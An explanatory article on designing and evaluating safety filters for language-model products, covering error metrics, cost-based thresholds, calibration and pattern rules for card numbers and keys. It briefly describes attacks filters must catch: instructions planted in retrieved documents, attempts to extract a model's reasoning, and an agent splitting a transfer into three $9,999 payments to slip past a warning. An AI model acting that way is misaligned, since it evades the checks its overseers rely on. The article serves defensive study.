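# Safety filters for language models in coding, customer service and emotional support

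## What a safety filter does and how its errors are counted

A safety filter is a separate check that reads what goes into or comes out of a language model and lets it through, marks it, alters it or stops it. Companies use these filters in coding assistants, customer-service bots and emotional-support apps, and the right filter differs by product because the same words carry different risks. "How do I end it?", typed to a coding assistant, is probably about a program stuck in a loop. A customer-service bot can treat it as a question about a subscription. In an emotional-support app, it may be the first sign that someone is thinking about suicide.

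Language models also refuse some requests without any filter, because their developers train them to. The model writes these refusals itself, as ordinary text. Many products use both training and filters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes training models to respond safely and then adding separate checks on inputs and outputs. Programmers can tell the two kinds of refusal apart in the data they get back. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers using Claude models, a reply stopped by a filter ends with a special "refusal" code, while the model's own refusal arrives as a standard text response.

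*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes IBM's filter system, gives reasons for keeping the check outside the model. Safeguards built into a model can have blind spots, and a business cannot easily adapt them to its own rules. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) mentions drawbacks of an outside check, which adds delay, uses memory and is one more component that can malfunction.

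Filters come in three kinds. A pattern rule is a fixed test on characters: a regular expression (a formula for a shape of text, such as sixteen digits in a row), a word list, or a checksum (an arithmetic check that valid card numbers pass and most random numbers fail). It gives the same answer every time and ignores meaning. A trained classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the one it guards, trained on labelled examples to score a text on each of a fixed set of categories, such as violence or self-harm. It never receives the written policy behind those labels, as OpenAI points out, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. A policy-reading model is a language model that reads a written policy along with the text and judges whether the text breaks it. Its operator can change the rules by editing the policy, but it needs more computing and takes longer to answer.

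### Where a filter can sit

Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that a parcel never came and asks for a refund to a card, giving the card number. An input filter checks the message before the main model processes it. The filter can catch abuse or an attempt to trick the model, and it can mask the card number.

The chatbot then looks up the shop's refund policy and the customer's order. These documents become part of what the model reads, so anyone who can add text to them can plant instructions there. NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, has a separate stage for checking them, which NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists alongside checks on inputs, outputs, tool use and the course of the dialogue. The checks on Anthropic's Claude Fable models cover memory, files, web search results and connected services as well as the latest message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched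 models in your conversation with Fable models*. They can therefore block a request because of text the user never typed.

Next the model may propose a tool call, which is a command to another program, in this case the one that pays out refunds. A filter can inspect the command before it runs and the tool's response afterwards. These checks matter most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools, because a payment is harder to reverse than a written reply. Microsoft's Foundry service supports four checkpoints: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. The two tool checkpoints apply only to agents and were still in preview in mid-2026. An agent's own set of filters entirely replaces the set on its underlying model, and if the operator leaves out the tool checkpoints, tool calls and responses are not scanned.

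The reply is the last thing to be checked. Chat products usually stream it, showing words as the model produces them, so an output filter must either hold text back until it has been checked or check it as it appears and cut the reply off if necessary. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply before its first word or partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises programmers to discard any partial text, though a user watching the stream may already have read some of it.

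According to NVIDIA, input and output checks are the most common of these. Operators can also run filters on stored conversations. François and colleagues note that delay matters much less there, so operators can use a larger and slower model than would be practical in a live chat.

### What can happen to a message

Finding a risk and acting on it are separate steps. In IBM's system, detectors send their findings to a policy manager, which applies the rule the customer has chosen. The same finding can therefore lead to a warning in one product and masking in another.

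The filter allows most messages. When it flags a message, it marks it for a further step, such as a review by staff or a banner with a crisis line, while the conversation continues. Microsoft calls this "annotate" and offers it for models but not for agents, where a detected risk always leads to a block. When the filter redacts a message, it masks part of the text and passes on the rest, as with the card number above. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes altering the input in this way as an alternative to rejecting it.

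A fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic does this with many biology and hacking questions sent to its Fable models, on the grounds that a weaker model gives an attacker less help. It blocks attempts to extract a Fable model's reasoning instead of passing them to another model.

The remaining outcome is to hand the conversation to a person. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of filters for mental health chatbots, lists this as a possible response to a sign of danger, along with changing tone and offering crisis resources. It also explains why blocking is not always the cautious choice. A coding assistant can safely refuse to write malicious code, but a support app that ends the conversation when someone mentions self-harm may cut that person off from help and teach them not to mention it again.

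### Counting the errors

A filter can miss a harmful message, which is a false negative, or catch a harmless one, which is a false positive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* recounts that in June 2026 a writer for the newsletter asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system handed the question to a weaker model. One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, so evaluators run the filter on messages whose correct labels they already have and count four kinds of result. The numbers below are invented.

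| | Filter acts | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless messages | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful (20 of 1,000, or 2%). Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches (18 of 20, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it catches (49 of 980, or 5%). Many papers instead report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate (95% here). Precision is the share of caught messages that are harmful (18 of 67, or 27%).

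When harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate is wrong nearly three out of four times it acts, because 5% of the harmless messages is more messages than 90% of the harmful ones. Accuracy, the share of all messages handled correctly, does not show how often the filter is wrong when it acts. It is 94.9% for the filter in the table and would be 98% for a filter that never acted.

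F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the table, F1 is 0.41. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so high recall cannot make up for poor precision. F1 also gives the two equal weight, which few product teams would choose if they considered the consequences of each type of error.

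Precision and F1 for the same filter change with the share of harmful messages in the test. That share is usually far higher in test sets than in real traffic, because evaluators would otherwise have to label thousands of messages to find a few dozen harmful ones. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) used 200 positive and 1,000 negative conversations for each category, then reweighted the results to match production traffic, where the base rate for harassment was 0.88%. The invented filter above would have a precision of 78% on the test mix before reweighting, but 14% at the harassment base rate.

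The same effect appears within one published test. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports results for a filter from the health company Verily on 1,800 items. Crises of all kinds made up about half of the items, and the filter's specificity and precision for them were both 99.2%. For abuse, which made up about 7% of the items, specificity was almost the same at 99.0%, but precision fell to 88.6%. Precision should be even lower in a support app where abuse comes up less often.

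Trained classifiers and some other filters produce a score. The model tested in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), for example, returns a probability, which ordinary program code uses to allow or block the message. The threshold is the score above which the filter acts. Raising it lets more messages through, both harmless and harmful, and lowering it stops more of both. Where to set it depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does. If a higher threshold made the invented filter flag 14 harmful and 10 harmless messages, recall would drop to 70%, precision would rise to 58% and F1 would rise to 0.64. Whether that is an improvement depends on what was in the four additional harmful messages it missed.

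A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these trade-offs by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, AUROC, is 1.0 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A change in the base rate alone does not affect AUROC.

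AUROC can make two filters look closer than they are in use, because much of the area comes from thresholds that no operator would pick. Farinhas and colleagues at the digital health company Sword Health compared their own classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.982, with Meta's general-purpose filter Llama Guard 3, which had 0.970. With each threshold set to catch 90% of unsafe messages, Llama Guard 3 had a false-positive rate of 6.6%, about twice their classifier's 3.1%. The test set held only about 42 unsafe messages, so different scores on a few of them would change these rates noticeably.

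Changing a filter's threshold only trades false positives against misses. To reduce false positives without more misses, developers have to improve the filter itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one attempt, in which the company rewrote the rules defining what its biology classifier should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. That figure counts correct and mistaken fallbacks together, so it gives neither a false-positive rate nor a recall. On recall, Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on dual-use research, meaning work that can serve both harmful and legitimate ends.

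### The unit of judgement

The table counts messages, but evaluators can also count conversations, and a filter can judge each message with or without the earlier ones. These choices affect what a filter can catch. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped chat from the gaming platform into 50-line conversations because the same line can be harmless or part of an adult's grooming of a child, depending on the lines around it. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), the system correctly caught 126 scams, 94 of them by reading the conversation rather than any single message. François and colleagues warn that developers train some classifiers on isolated pieces of text and then use them on dialogue.

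The base rate also depends on whether you count messages or conversations. In the test set of Farinhas and colleagues, psychologists judged each user message in the context of the conversation up to that point and marked 3.7% of 1,134 messages as unsafe. Those messages appeared in 25.4% of the 67 conversations, so the rate is almost seven times as high when you count conversations.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) scored one filter per conversation and per message, using 400 simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled. Per conversation, its recall was 92% and its false-positive rate was 15%. Per message, its recall was 57% and its false-positive rate was 4%. A reader who saw the two recall figures in separate papers would think they came from different filters, one good and one poor.

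Most of the gap in recall comes from timing. Of the 264 conversations that contained a risk, the filter first raised the alarm at the same message as the psychologists in 146, one message later in 37, and two or more messages later in 55. It raised the alarm early in 5 and raised no alarm in 21. A late alarm still counts as a catch for the conversation, but each risky message before it counts as a miss. It is hard to tell from these data how much the delay matters, because the psychologists also disagreed about timing. In a quarter of the conversations where more than one psychologist saw a risk, they placed its start more than one message apart.

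False alarms, by contrast, become more likely as a conversation gets longer, because each message gives the filter another chance to be wrong. If a filter wrongly flagged 4% of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about a third of harmless ten-message conversations. Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true share is smaller, but an operator who looks only at the rate per message will still underestimate how many users are interrupted.

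A filter's scores also depend on how many reviewers must judge a conversation unsafe for it to count as unsafe. Areias and colleagues required only one psychologist to do so. When they required a majority instead, the same filter's precision for threats to other people dropped from 84% to 55%.

Even a miss rate with a clear unit can mislead if its denominator is unclear. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real sessions with a mental health chatbot, gives three figures for missed cases of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The first is a rate among sessions that a second model had flagged and the safety classifier had missed. The second is a count over all the sessions. The third is an upper limit on the share of all conversations with a miss, based on a random sample of 600 that clinicians reviewed. When such a sample contains no misses, the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided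 by the sample size, here 0.5%. This limit is reassuring about the average conversation but is much weaker evidence about recall, because if 1% of conversations involved such a risk, a filter could miss half of them and stay within the limit.

For agents, a filter may have to judge a whole series of actions as one unit, and François and colleagues call for classifiers that do this. In their example, a banking agent makes three transfers of $9,999 in quick succession, where a single transfer of $30,000 would have set off a warning. A filter that examines each transfer separately finds nothing wrong with any of them.

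## How the deployment sets the rules and the threshold

A frustrated user might type "If this isn't fixed today I'm going to kill myself" to a coding assistant, a parcel firm's bot or an emotional-support app. In a coding assistant, "this" is most likely a bug and the threat is most likely a figure of speech. The assistant should help fix the bug, and it can add a crisis number in case the user means it. Refusing would neither fix the bug nor help a user in danger. The parcel firm's bot should look up the parcel, give the crisis number and pass the chat to a member of staff who can find out what is wrong, since the parcel might contain medicine. The support app should take the sentence literally until it has reason not to, because people bring real suicidal thoughts to such an app. It should ask the user directly about suicide, show crisis resources and keep the conversation going.

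The words alone cannot show what the user means. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, collected what teenagers typed on their phones. In one high-risk group, staff read all 8,247 entries that a word list had picked out, and only 53% were related to suicide. Of those, an estimated 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, and 14.5% were sincere expressions of the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This distinction is hard to write down as rules. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) describes a system with one rule that escalates direct statements about suicide and another that suppresses alarms over idioms containing high-risk words, and the sentence above fits both.

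The table gives a reasonable starting set of requirements for each product.

| | Coding assistant | Customer-service bot | Emotional-support app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Working malicious code; destructive commands without approval; leaked passwords and keys | Other customers' data; refunds the firm has not authorised | Replies that encourage self-harm or explain methods |
| Flag only | Possible crisis; security requests with an unclear purpose | Possible crisis; threats to staff | Suicidal thoughts; threats to others; signs of abuse |
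| Allow | "Kill the process"; ordinary security work | Angry complaints; the customer's own order details | Grief, anger, past trauma, depression, metaphors |
| Cost of a miss | Stolen credentials, deleted data, help for an attacker | Leaked data, lost money | A person in danger gets no help |
| Cost of a false alarm | Interrupted work; developers switch the filter off | A lost sale or an extra call to staff | Small for a banner; large if the conversation ends |
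| Response available | Refusal, fallback, request for approval | Masking, transfer to staff | Crisis resources, change of tone, human review |
| Time budget | Very short while someone types; longer before a command runs | Short in chat; longer before a payment | Short for each message; prompt human review of a crisis |

*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives a typical limit of 50 milliseconds for a filter that must finish before the main model starts to answer. That limit rules out many larger models. Farinhas and colleagues considered reasoning models with 20 to 120 billion parameters too slow for real-time checks in mental health apps, although such models handle complicated policies better.

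### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful message through, and C_false the cost of acting on a harmless one. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the filter does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the threshold:

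t = C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) credits the proof to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Only the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm matters. An operator therefore only has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, without putting a dollar value on a life or a lost customer.

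| One miss costs as much as | Threshold | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 99 false alarms | 0.01 | Showing a crisis banner in a support app |
| 4 false alarms | 0.2 | Passing a threatening message to staff |
| 0.25 false alarms | 0.8 | Refusing a coding request because of rude language |

In the last row, a miss does almost no damage but a false alarm stops someone's work, so the filter should have a fairly high threshold for acting.

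The threshold depends on the response as well as the risk, because a response with a smaller loss needs less evidence to justify it. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a miss has a loss of 20, a false alarm 5 and human review 1. Without review, the filter should act when the probability of harm, p, exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 0.2. With review available, doing nothing has an expected loss of 20p, automatic action has an expected loss of 5 × (1 − p), and review always has a loss of 1. The same score therefore needs two thresholds, with no action below 0.05, human review between 0.05 and 0.8, and automatic action above 0.8.

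Suppose the same example also includes a banner, where an unneeded banner adds a loss of 0.1 and a needed one prevents half the harm of a miss. The expected loss is then lowest if the filter does nothing below about 0.01, shows a banner up to about 0.09, asks for human review up to 0.8 and blocks above that. In a support app, where refusal can do harm, a wrong block would carry a higher loss and the last threshold would move up.

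The calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and always have time. *Beyond Simulations* shows how much the threshold changes their workload. A judge model read each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025 four times, and one flag made a conversation a candidate for review. Once those already caught by the app's own classifier were removed, clinicians had 276 to read. Another 10,000 conversations, from December, needed three flags out of four, which left 68. The higher threshold probably lost little, because clinicians confirmed no case in which the app had failed to offer crisis resources among the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags.

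How likely a problem is also differs from how severe it would be. A filter may be certain that someone is describing mild distress, or unsure whether someone is about to die. The mental health company SonderMind (2026) divides messages into those with no issue, disclosures without an active crisis, and high-risk situations. Disclosures lead to resources while the chat continues, and high-risk situations lead to a fixed block. To separate such cases, a filter needs to estimate a probability for each level of severity and weigh the harm from errors at each level separately.

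### Why the score must be a calibrated probability

The formula works only if the score is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 20% of messages with a score of 0.2 are harmful. Researchers measure how far a filter is from this with the expected calibration error. They sort its predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

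Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six open general-purpose models and four dedicated safety filters on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven public test sets. Half of the items were harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. They are small models from earlier generations, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found unreliable probabilities in dedicated filters too, including Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which were among the most accurate in its tests. An operator therefore can't assume that an accurate filter's scores will be usable in the cost formula.

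Temperature scaling often reduces calibration error. It converts each score to log-odds, divides by a single number (the temperature) and converts back. Developers fit the temperature on labelled examples, and a value above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. Hu's fitted temperatures ran from 2.7 for OLMo 2 to 9.0 for Llama 3.1, and the correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. A raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 at the lower temperature and 0.62 at the higher one. Scaling does not change the order of the messages or any decision at a threshold of 0.5, but at a blocking threshold of 0.8, a message whose score fell from 0.99 to 0.62 would now go through.

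Rescaling a filter's scores cannot add detail that they lack. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of the filter's scores were at zero or one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter kept only about a tenth of its recall. For a filter that gave only a label, rescaling with a single temperature reduced the calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. Scores can also lack detail when a language model is asked to state its confidence. According to *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), the stated numbers rank cases well but are too coarse for setting a threshold precisely.

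A well-calibrated score becomes inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose developers calibrate a filter on a test set that is half harmful, and it gives a message a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In a product where 1% of messages are harmful, the odds before reading the message are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. An operator who wanted to act on messages that are at least 50% likely to be harmful would have to set the threshold at 0.99 on the original scale. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives a general formula for this adjustment. The formula is valid only if the product's harmful and harmless messages each resemble those of the same class in the test set.

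These corrections make the usual threshold of 0.5 hard to defend as a default. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tested filters in Southeast Asian languages, found that two of them, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, had their highest F1 at a threshold of about 0.1. That is the best threshold for F1 on one test set, and a product for which missing harmful content is worse than blocking safe content, or the reverse, would need a different one.

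### How the base rate changes precision

Bayes' rule gives the precision a filter will have in a new product. The share of all messages that are harmful and caught is recall × base rate. The share that are harmless and caught is false-positive rate × (1 − base rate). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

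The table applies a filter to 100,000 messages at three base rates. The filter has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.03, close to what Farinhas and colleagues measured for their classifier. The first base rate comes from their test conversations with a mental health chatbot. The other two come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured the share of suicide-related entries on the phones of high-risk teenagers and of a younger, lower-risk group.

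| Base rate | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 3,330 | 2,889 | 54% |
| 0.44% | 396 | 2,987 | 12% |
| 0.06% | 54 | 2,998 | 2% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, while correct catches fall by a factor of about 60. The lowest base rate is realistic for a general chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

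For half its flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.06%, a filter with 90% recall could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 1,850. Some filters rarely flag harmless text. The word list that Bloom and colleagues built for teenagers had a recall of 86% and a precision of 57% in the high-risk group, which implies that it flagged roughly 0.3% of harmless entries. Its F1 still fell from 0.68 in that group to 0.40 in the lower-risk group. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians found a risk in 6 of 600 randomly chosen conversations. The judge model caught all six and cleared 99.2% of the others, but its precision was only 54.5% because it also flagged five harmless conversations.

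A filter with low precision can still be useful. At a precision of 2%, the filter in the table raises about 55 false alarms for each harmful message it catches. That is worthwhile for a banner if one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, but it wastes staff time if one miss is only as bad as four. Even when the filter is worthwhile on average, an operator should check whether a higher threshold would do better, because many of the individual flags may do more harm than good.

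### Why a benchmark score does not transfer

A benchmark score combines a filter's two error rates with one mix of messages, one definition of harm and often an implicit view of the costs. A new product can change all of these. Hu compares models by their expected cost per message, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as λ:

cost = (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate + base rate × λ × miss rate

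OLMo 2 missed 54% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B, which had the highest F1 of the six general-purpose models, missed 9% and wrongly flagged 19%. If 5% of items are harmful and a miss counts the same as a false alarm, OLMo 2 does better, with about 12 errors per 100 items against 18 for Qwen2.5-32B, but a filter that never flagged anything would make only 5. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen2.5-32B does better, with a weighted total of about 22 per 100 items against 36 for OLMo 2.

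The definition of harm can matter more than the mix. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm. It missed half of the harmful items in Hu's comparison, and many of the items it missed were outside those four types. A parcel firm that installed it to catch leaked addresses would have the same problem, even if the filter scored well on hate speech.

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) varied only the strictness of the rules. Annotators graded 4,000 prompts and replies on five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. A strict policy prohibited everything above benign, a moderate one also allowed low severity, and a loose one prohibited only the top two levels. Even with a new threshold for each policy, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one.

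Part of this fall occurs because F1 tends to drop when a smaller share of items break the policy. Half of the items break the strict policy, but only a quarter break the loose one. The strict scores can also make a filter look better than it is. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.7 on prompts, the same score a filter would get by flagging every item. Comparing filters under the same policy is safer, and the differences between them are still large. Under the loose policy, the filter that Ding and colleagues trained to grade severity scored 78.3.

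Before moving a filter to a new product, an operator needs a labelled sample of that product's traffic. The sample should be large enough to measure recall and the false-positive rate separately, and its labels should follow the new product's rules.

### Adapting one filter to many products

The simplest way to adapt a filter is to let the operator change its settings. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each firm choose which categories count as unsafe and how sensitive the filter is to each. Ding and colleagues instead give each text a severity score from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose rules. An operator with labelled examples can use them to fit the threshold. The scores measure severity rather than probability, so the cost formula does not apply to them directly.

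Neither approach helps when a product needs a rule that the filter has never encountered. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, give the example of dating, which may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for children. They trained their filter for Roblox on several datasets, keeping each one's original categories, so that it would follow the definitions it receives instead of memorising one list. *SingGuard* (2026) goes further by training the model on the same content under different rules and changing the correct answer to match. For instance, an unsafe message becomes safe when an exemption is added to the rule. On tests with changing rules, its filter was 74% accurate, against 65% for a general model without this training.

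Rules are harder for models to apply when they interact. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models a conversation and a policy of about 20 rules and asked which rules the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. That fell to 35.3% when the rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy was rewritten in invented concepts. The test is strict, since a model that judged each of 20 independent rules correctly 97% of the time would get the whole set right in only 54% of cases. A firm that only wants to know whether a message breaks any rule doesn't need an exact match, but one whose response depends on which rule was broken should test models on the exceptions it has written.

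A filter can also learn from its mistakes after launch. *LiSA* (2026) describes a system that turns failures in one deployment into local rules and applies a broad rule only when the evidence for it is strong enough. Filters adapted this way outperformed the same filters without adaptation. Such a system requires someone to make a policy decision about which outcomes count as failures.

### Who should set the rules

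*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes users, organisations and regulators as sources of the policies that filters receive at run time. Model makers also set rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which governs the model's own behaviour, separates root-level rules from defaults that developers or users can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the resulting order of authority a chain of command. Separate filters could use the same structure, with some rules fixed for every product and others open to change.

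The threshold formula does not specify whose losses to count, so it matters who sets the threshold. False alarms mostly hurt the firm. *TWGuard* (2026) reports from field experience that they annoy users and increase maintenance costs. A miss may harm a user or a stranger. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms for society but only as bad as four for the firm, the firm will set its threshold at 0.2 instead of 0.01. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity can instead lead a firm to lower its threshold, and users then face needless refusals.

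This is a good reason for model makers or the law to set minimum rules where a miss could hurt people outside the conversation. A model maker can see attempts at misuse across many products, and it may accept extra false alarms, as Anthropic does with its "safety margin" for security requests. But it knows little about a parcel firm's refund policy or the age of an app's users. The deploying firm is better placed to write rules on such matters and to show that its threshold works on its own traffic.

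Legal duties can also require distinctions that a general filter does not make. Farinhas and colleagues separate self-harm from threats to others partly because clinicians have different obligations for each. A credible threat to an identifiable person can create a duty to protect that person, and signs of child abuse can create a duty to report. If a filter labels both as "violence", staff cannot tell from the label which procedure to follow.

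Users have a strong claim to set rules that mainly affect themselves, such as whether to see swearing. They should also be free to choose stricter rules than the firm's. Crisis detection is more difficult because, although a missed crisis harms the user, the person who switches detection off may be the one who most needs it. A support app could keep detection on but let users choose how it responds, for example by naming a friend to contact or hiding a banner they have already seen.

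## Pattern rules: regular expressions, word lists and checksums

A pattern rule can mask a card number before a shop's chatbot passes the message to its language model. To write the rule, a programmer has to describe what a card number looks like, usually with a regular expression. Most letters and digits in a regular expression stand for themselves. Other symbols stand for a kind of character, such as any digit, or for a number of repetitions.

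### Matching a card number

Most payment cards have 16 digits. The simplest pattern, `\d{16}`, means sixteen digits in a row. It finds 4111111111111111 but misses 4111 1111 1111 1111, which is how the number appears on a card. A better pattern allows for the gaps:

`\b(\d{4}[ -]?){3}\d{4}\b`

| Piece | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `\d{4}` | Four digits in a row |
| `[ -]?` | One space or hyphen, or nothing |
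| `(\d{4}[ -]?){3}` | Four digits and an optional separator, three times over |
| `\b` | The edge of a word or number; it takes up no characters |

Suppose a customer writes "My card is 4111 1111 1111 1111, please refund it." The regex engine, the program that does the matching, starts at the "M". The pattern needs a digit there, so the attempt fails and the engine tries again from the next character. When it reaches the "4", it matches three groups of four digits, each followed by a space, and then four more digits. The comma marks the end of the number, so the whole pattern matches and the filter can mask those 19 characters. If the last group had only three digits, the engine would backtrack, which means it would try treating the optional separators differently before giving up on that starting point.

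The edges stop the rule from matching the first 16 digits of a 20-digit tracking number, but they also cause misses. `\b` marks the edge between a word character (a letter, digit or underscore) and anything else. The rule misses "card4111111111111111" because there is no such edge between the "d" and the "4". Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, found a similar fault in a tool that scans code for leaked keys. Five of its rules missed a key or cut it short when the last character was a hyphen, because there is no such edge between a hyphen and a closing quotation mark. Hand-written tests rarely reveal such faults because their sample keys nearly always end in a letter or digit. For card numbers, it is safer to require that no digit comes directly before or after the match instead of using `\b`.

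Even a well-built pattern can match text that only looks like its target. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, for email addresses and North American phone numbers. Their rules rejected numbers with an impossible area code and looked nearby for signs of a part number or ISBN. They checked a sample of the matches by hand, and their estimates imply that about 77% of the email matches were real addresses but only 22% of the phone matches were real phone numbers. The combination of an @ sign and a domain has few uses other than email addresses, while ten-digit numbers have many. For example, 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, begins with the area code for Dallas, so the area-code rule would not reject it. The share of phone matches that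 are real should be higher in a customer-service chat, where people often give their phone numbers and seldom paste in code.

### The Luhn checksum

Phone numbers have no built-in test, but card numbers do. The last digit is a check digit, which the card issuer calculates from the others with a formula that Hans Peter Luhn of IBM patented in 1960. Scientific American's *The Math Trick Hidden in Your Credit Card Number* explains the steps:

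1. Set the last digit aside.
2. Starting from the right, double every other remaining digit, beginning with the first.
3. Where doubling gives a two-digit number, add its digits together, so that 7 becomes 14 and then 5.
4. Add up all the results and the last digit. The card number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

For the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the amounts are:

| Digit | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
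|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The total is 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits gives a passing total. The checksum therefore removes about 90% of chance matches among random 16-digit numbers.

Suppose a shop's chats contain 50 card numbers and 1,000 order numbers that also have 16 digits. The pattern alone matches all 1,050, so its precision is about 5%. Adding the checksum leaves the 50 card numbers and about 100 order numbers, which raises precision to 33%. This works only if the order numbers are effectively random. Many parcel and product codes include their own check digits, and if a firm calculated its order numbers with the Luhn formula, all of them would pass.

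Luhn designed the formula to catch typing errors, which is a drawback in a privacy filter. Changing any one digit makes a valid number fail the check, because the ten digits add ten different amounts to the total in both doubled and undoubled positions. A customer who mistypes one digit has still revealed the other fifteen, but the filter leaves the number unmasked. A firm that worries more about leaks than about order numbers masked by mistake should mask every match without using the checksum. Passing the check also does not prove that a card exists, as the test number shows.

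### Entropy as a test for random-looking strings

Some passwords and access keys have a recognisable form. Amazon's access keys begin with AKIA, for instance, so a fixed pattern can find them. Others have neither a set form nor a check digit, and for these a filter can measure how random the string looks. Shannon entropy does this by counting how evenly a string is spread over different characters:

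H = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is one character's share of the string, and the sum runs over all the different characters. The result is in bits per character.

The word "password" has eight letters. The s appears twice, so its share is 1/4 and it contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits. Each of the other six letters appears once and contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits, so the word's entropy is 2.75 bits. The invented key "x7Qm2Kf9Lp4Rz8Wd" has 16 different characters, each with a share of 1/16, so its entropy is 16 × (1/16 × 4) = 4 bits. *SecretSifter* (2026), which describes a tool for finding credentials in web traffic, gives a default threshold of 3.5, which correctly separates these two strings.

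An entropy threshold does not separate all strings so well. A string needs at least 12 different characters to reach 3.5 bits, so a ten-character password stays below the threshold however random it is. The ordinary word "uncopyrightable" has 15 different letters and scores 3.9. Entropy also ignores order, so "abcdefghijklmnop" scores the same 4 bits as the key.

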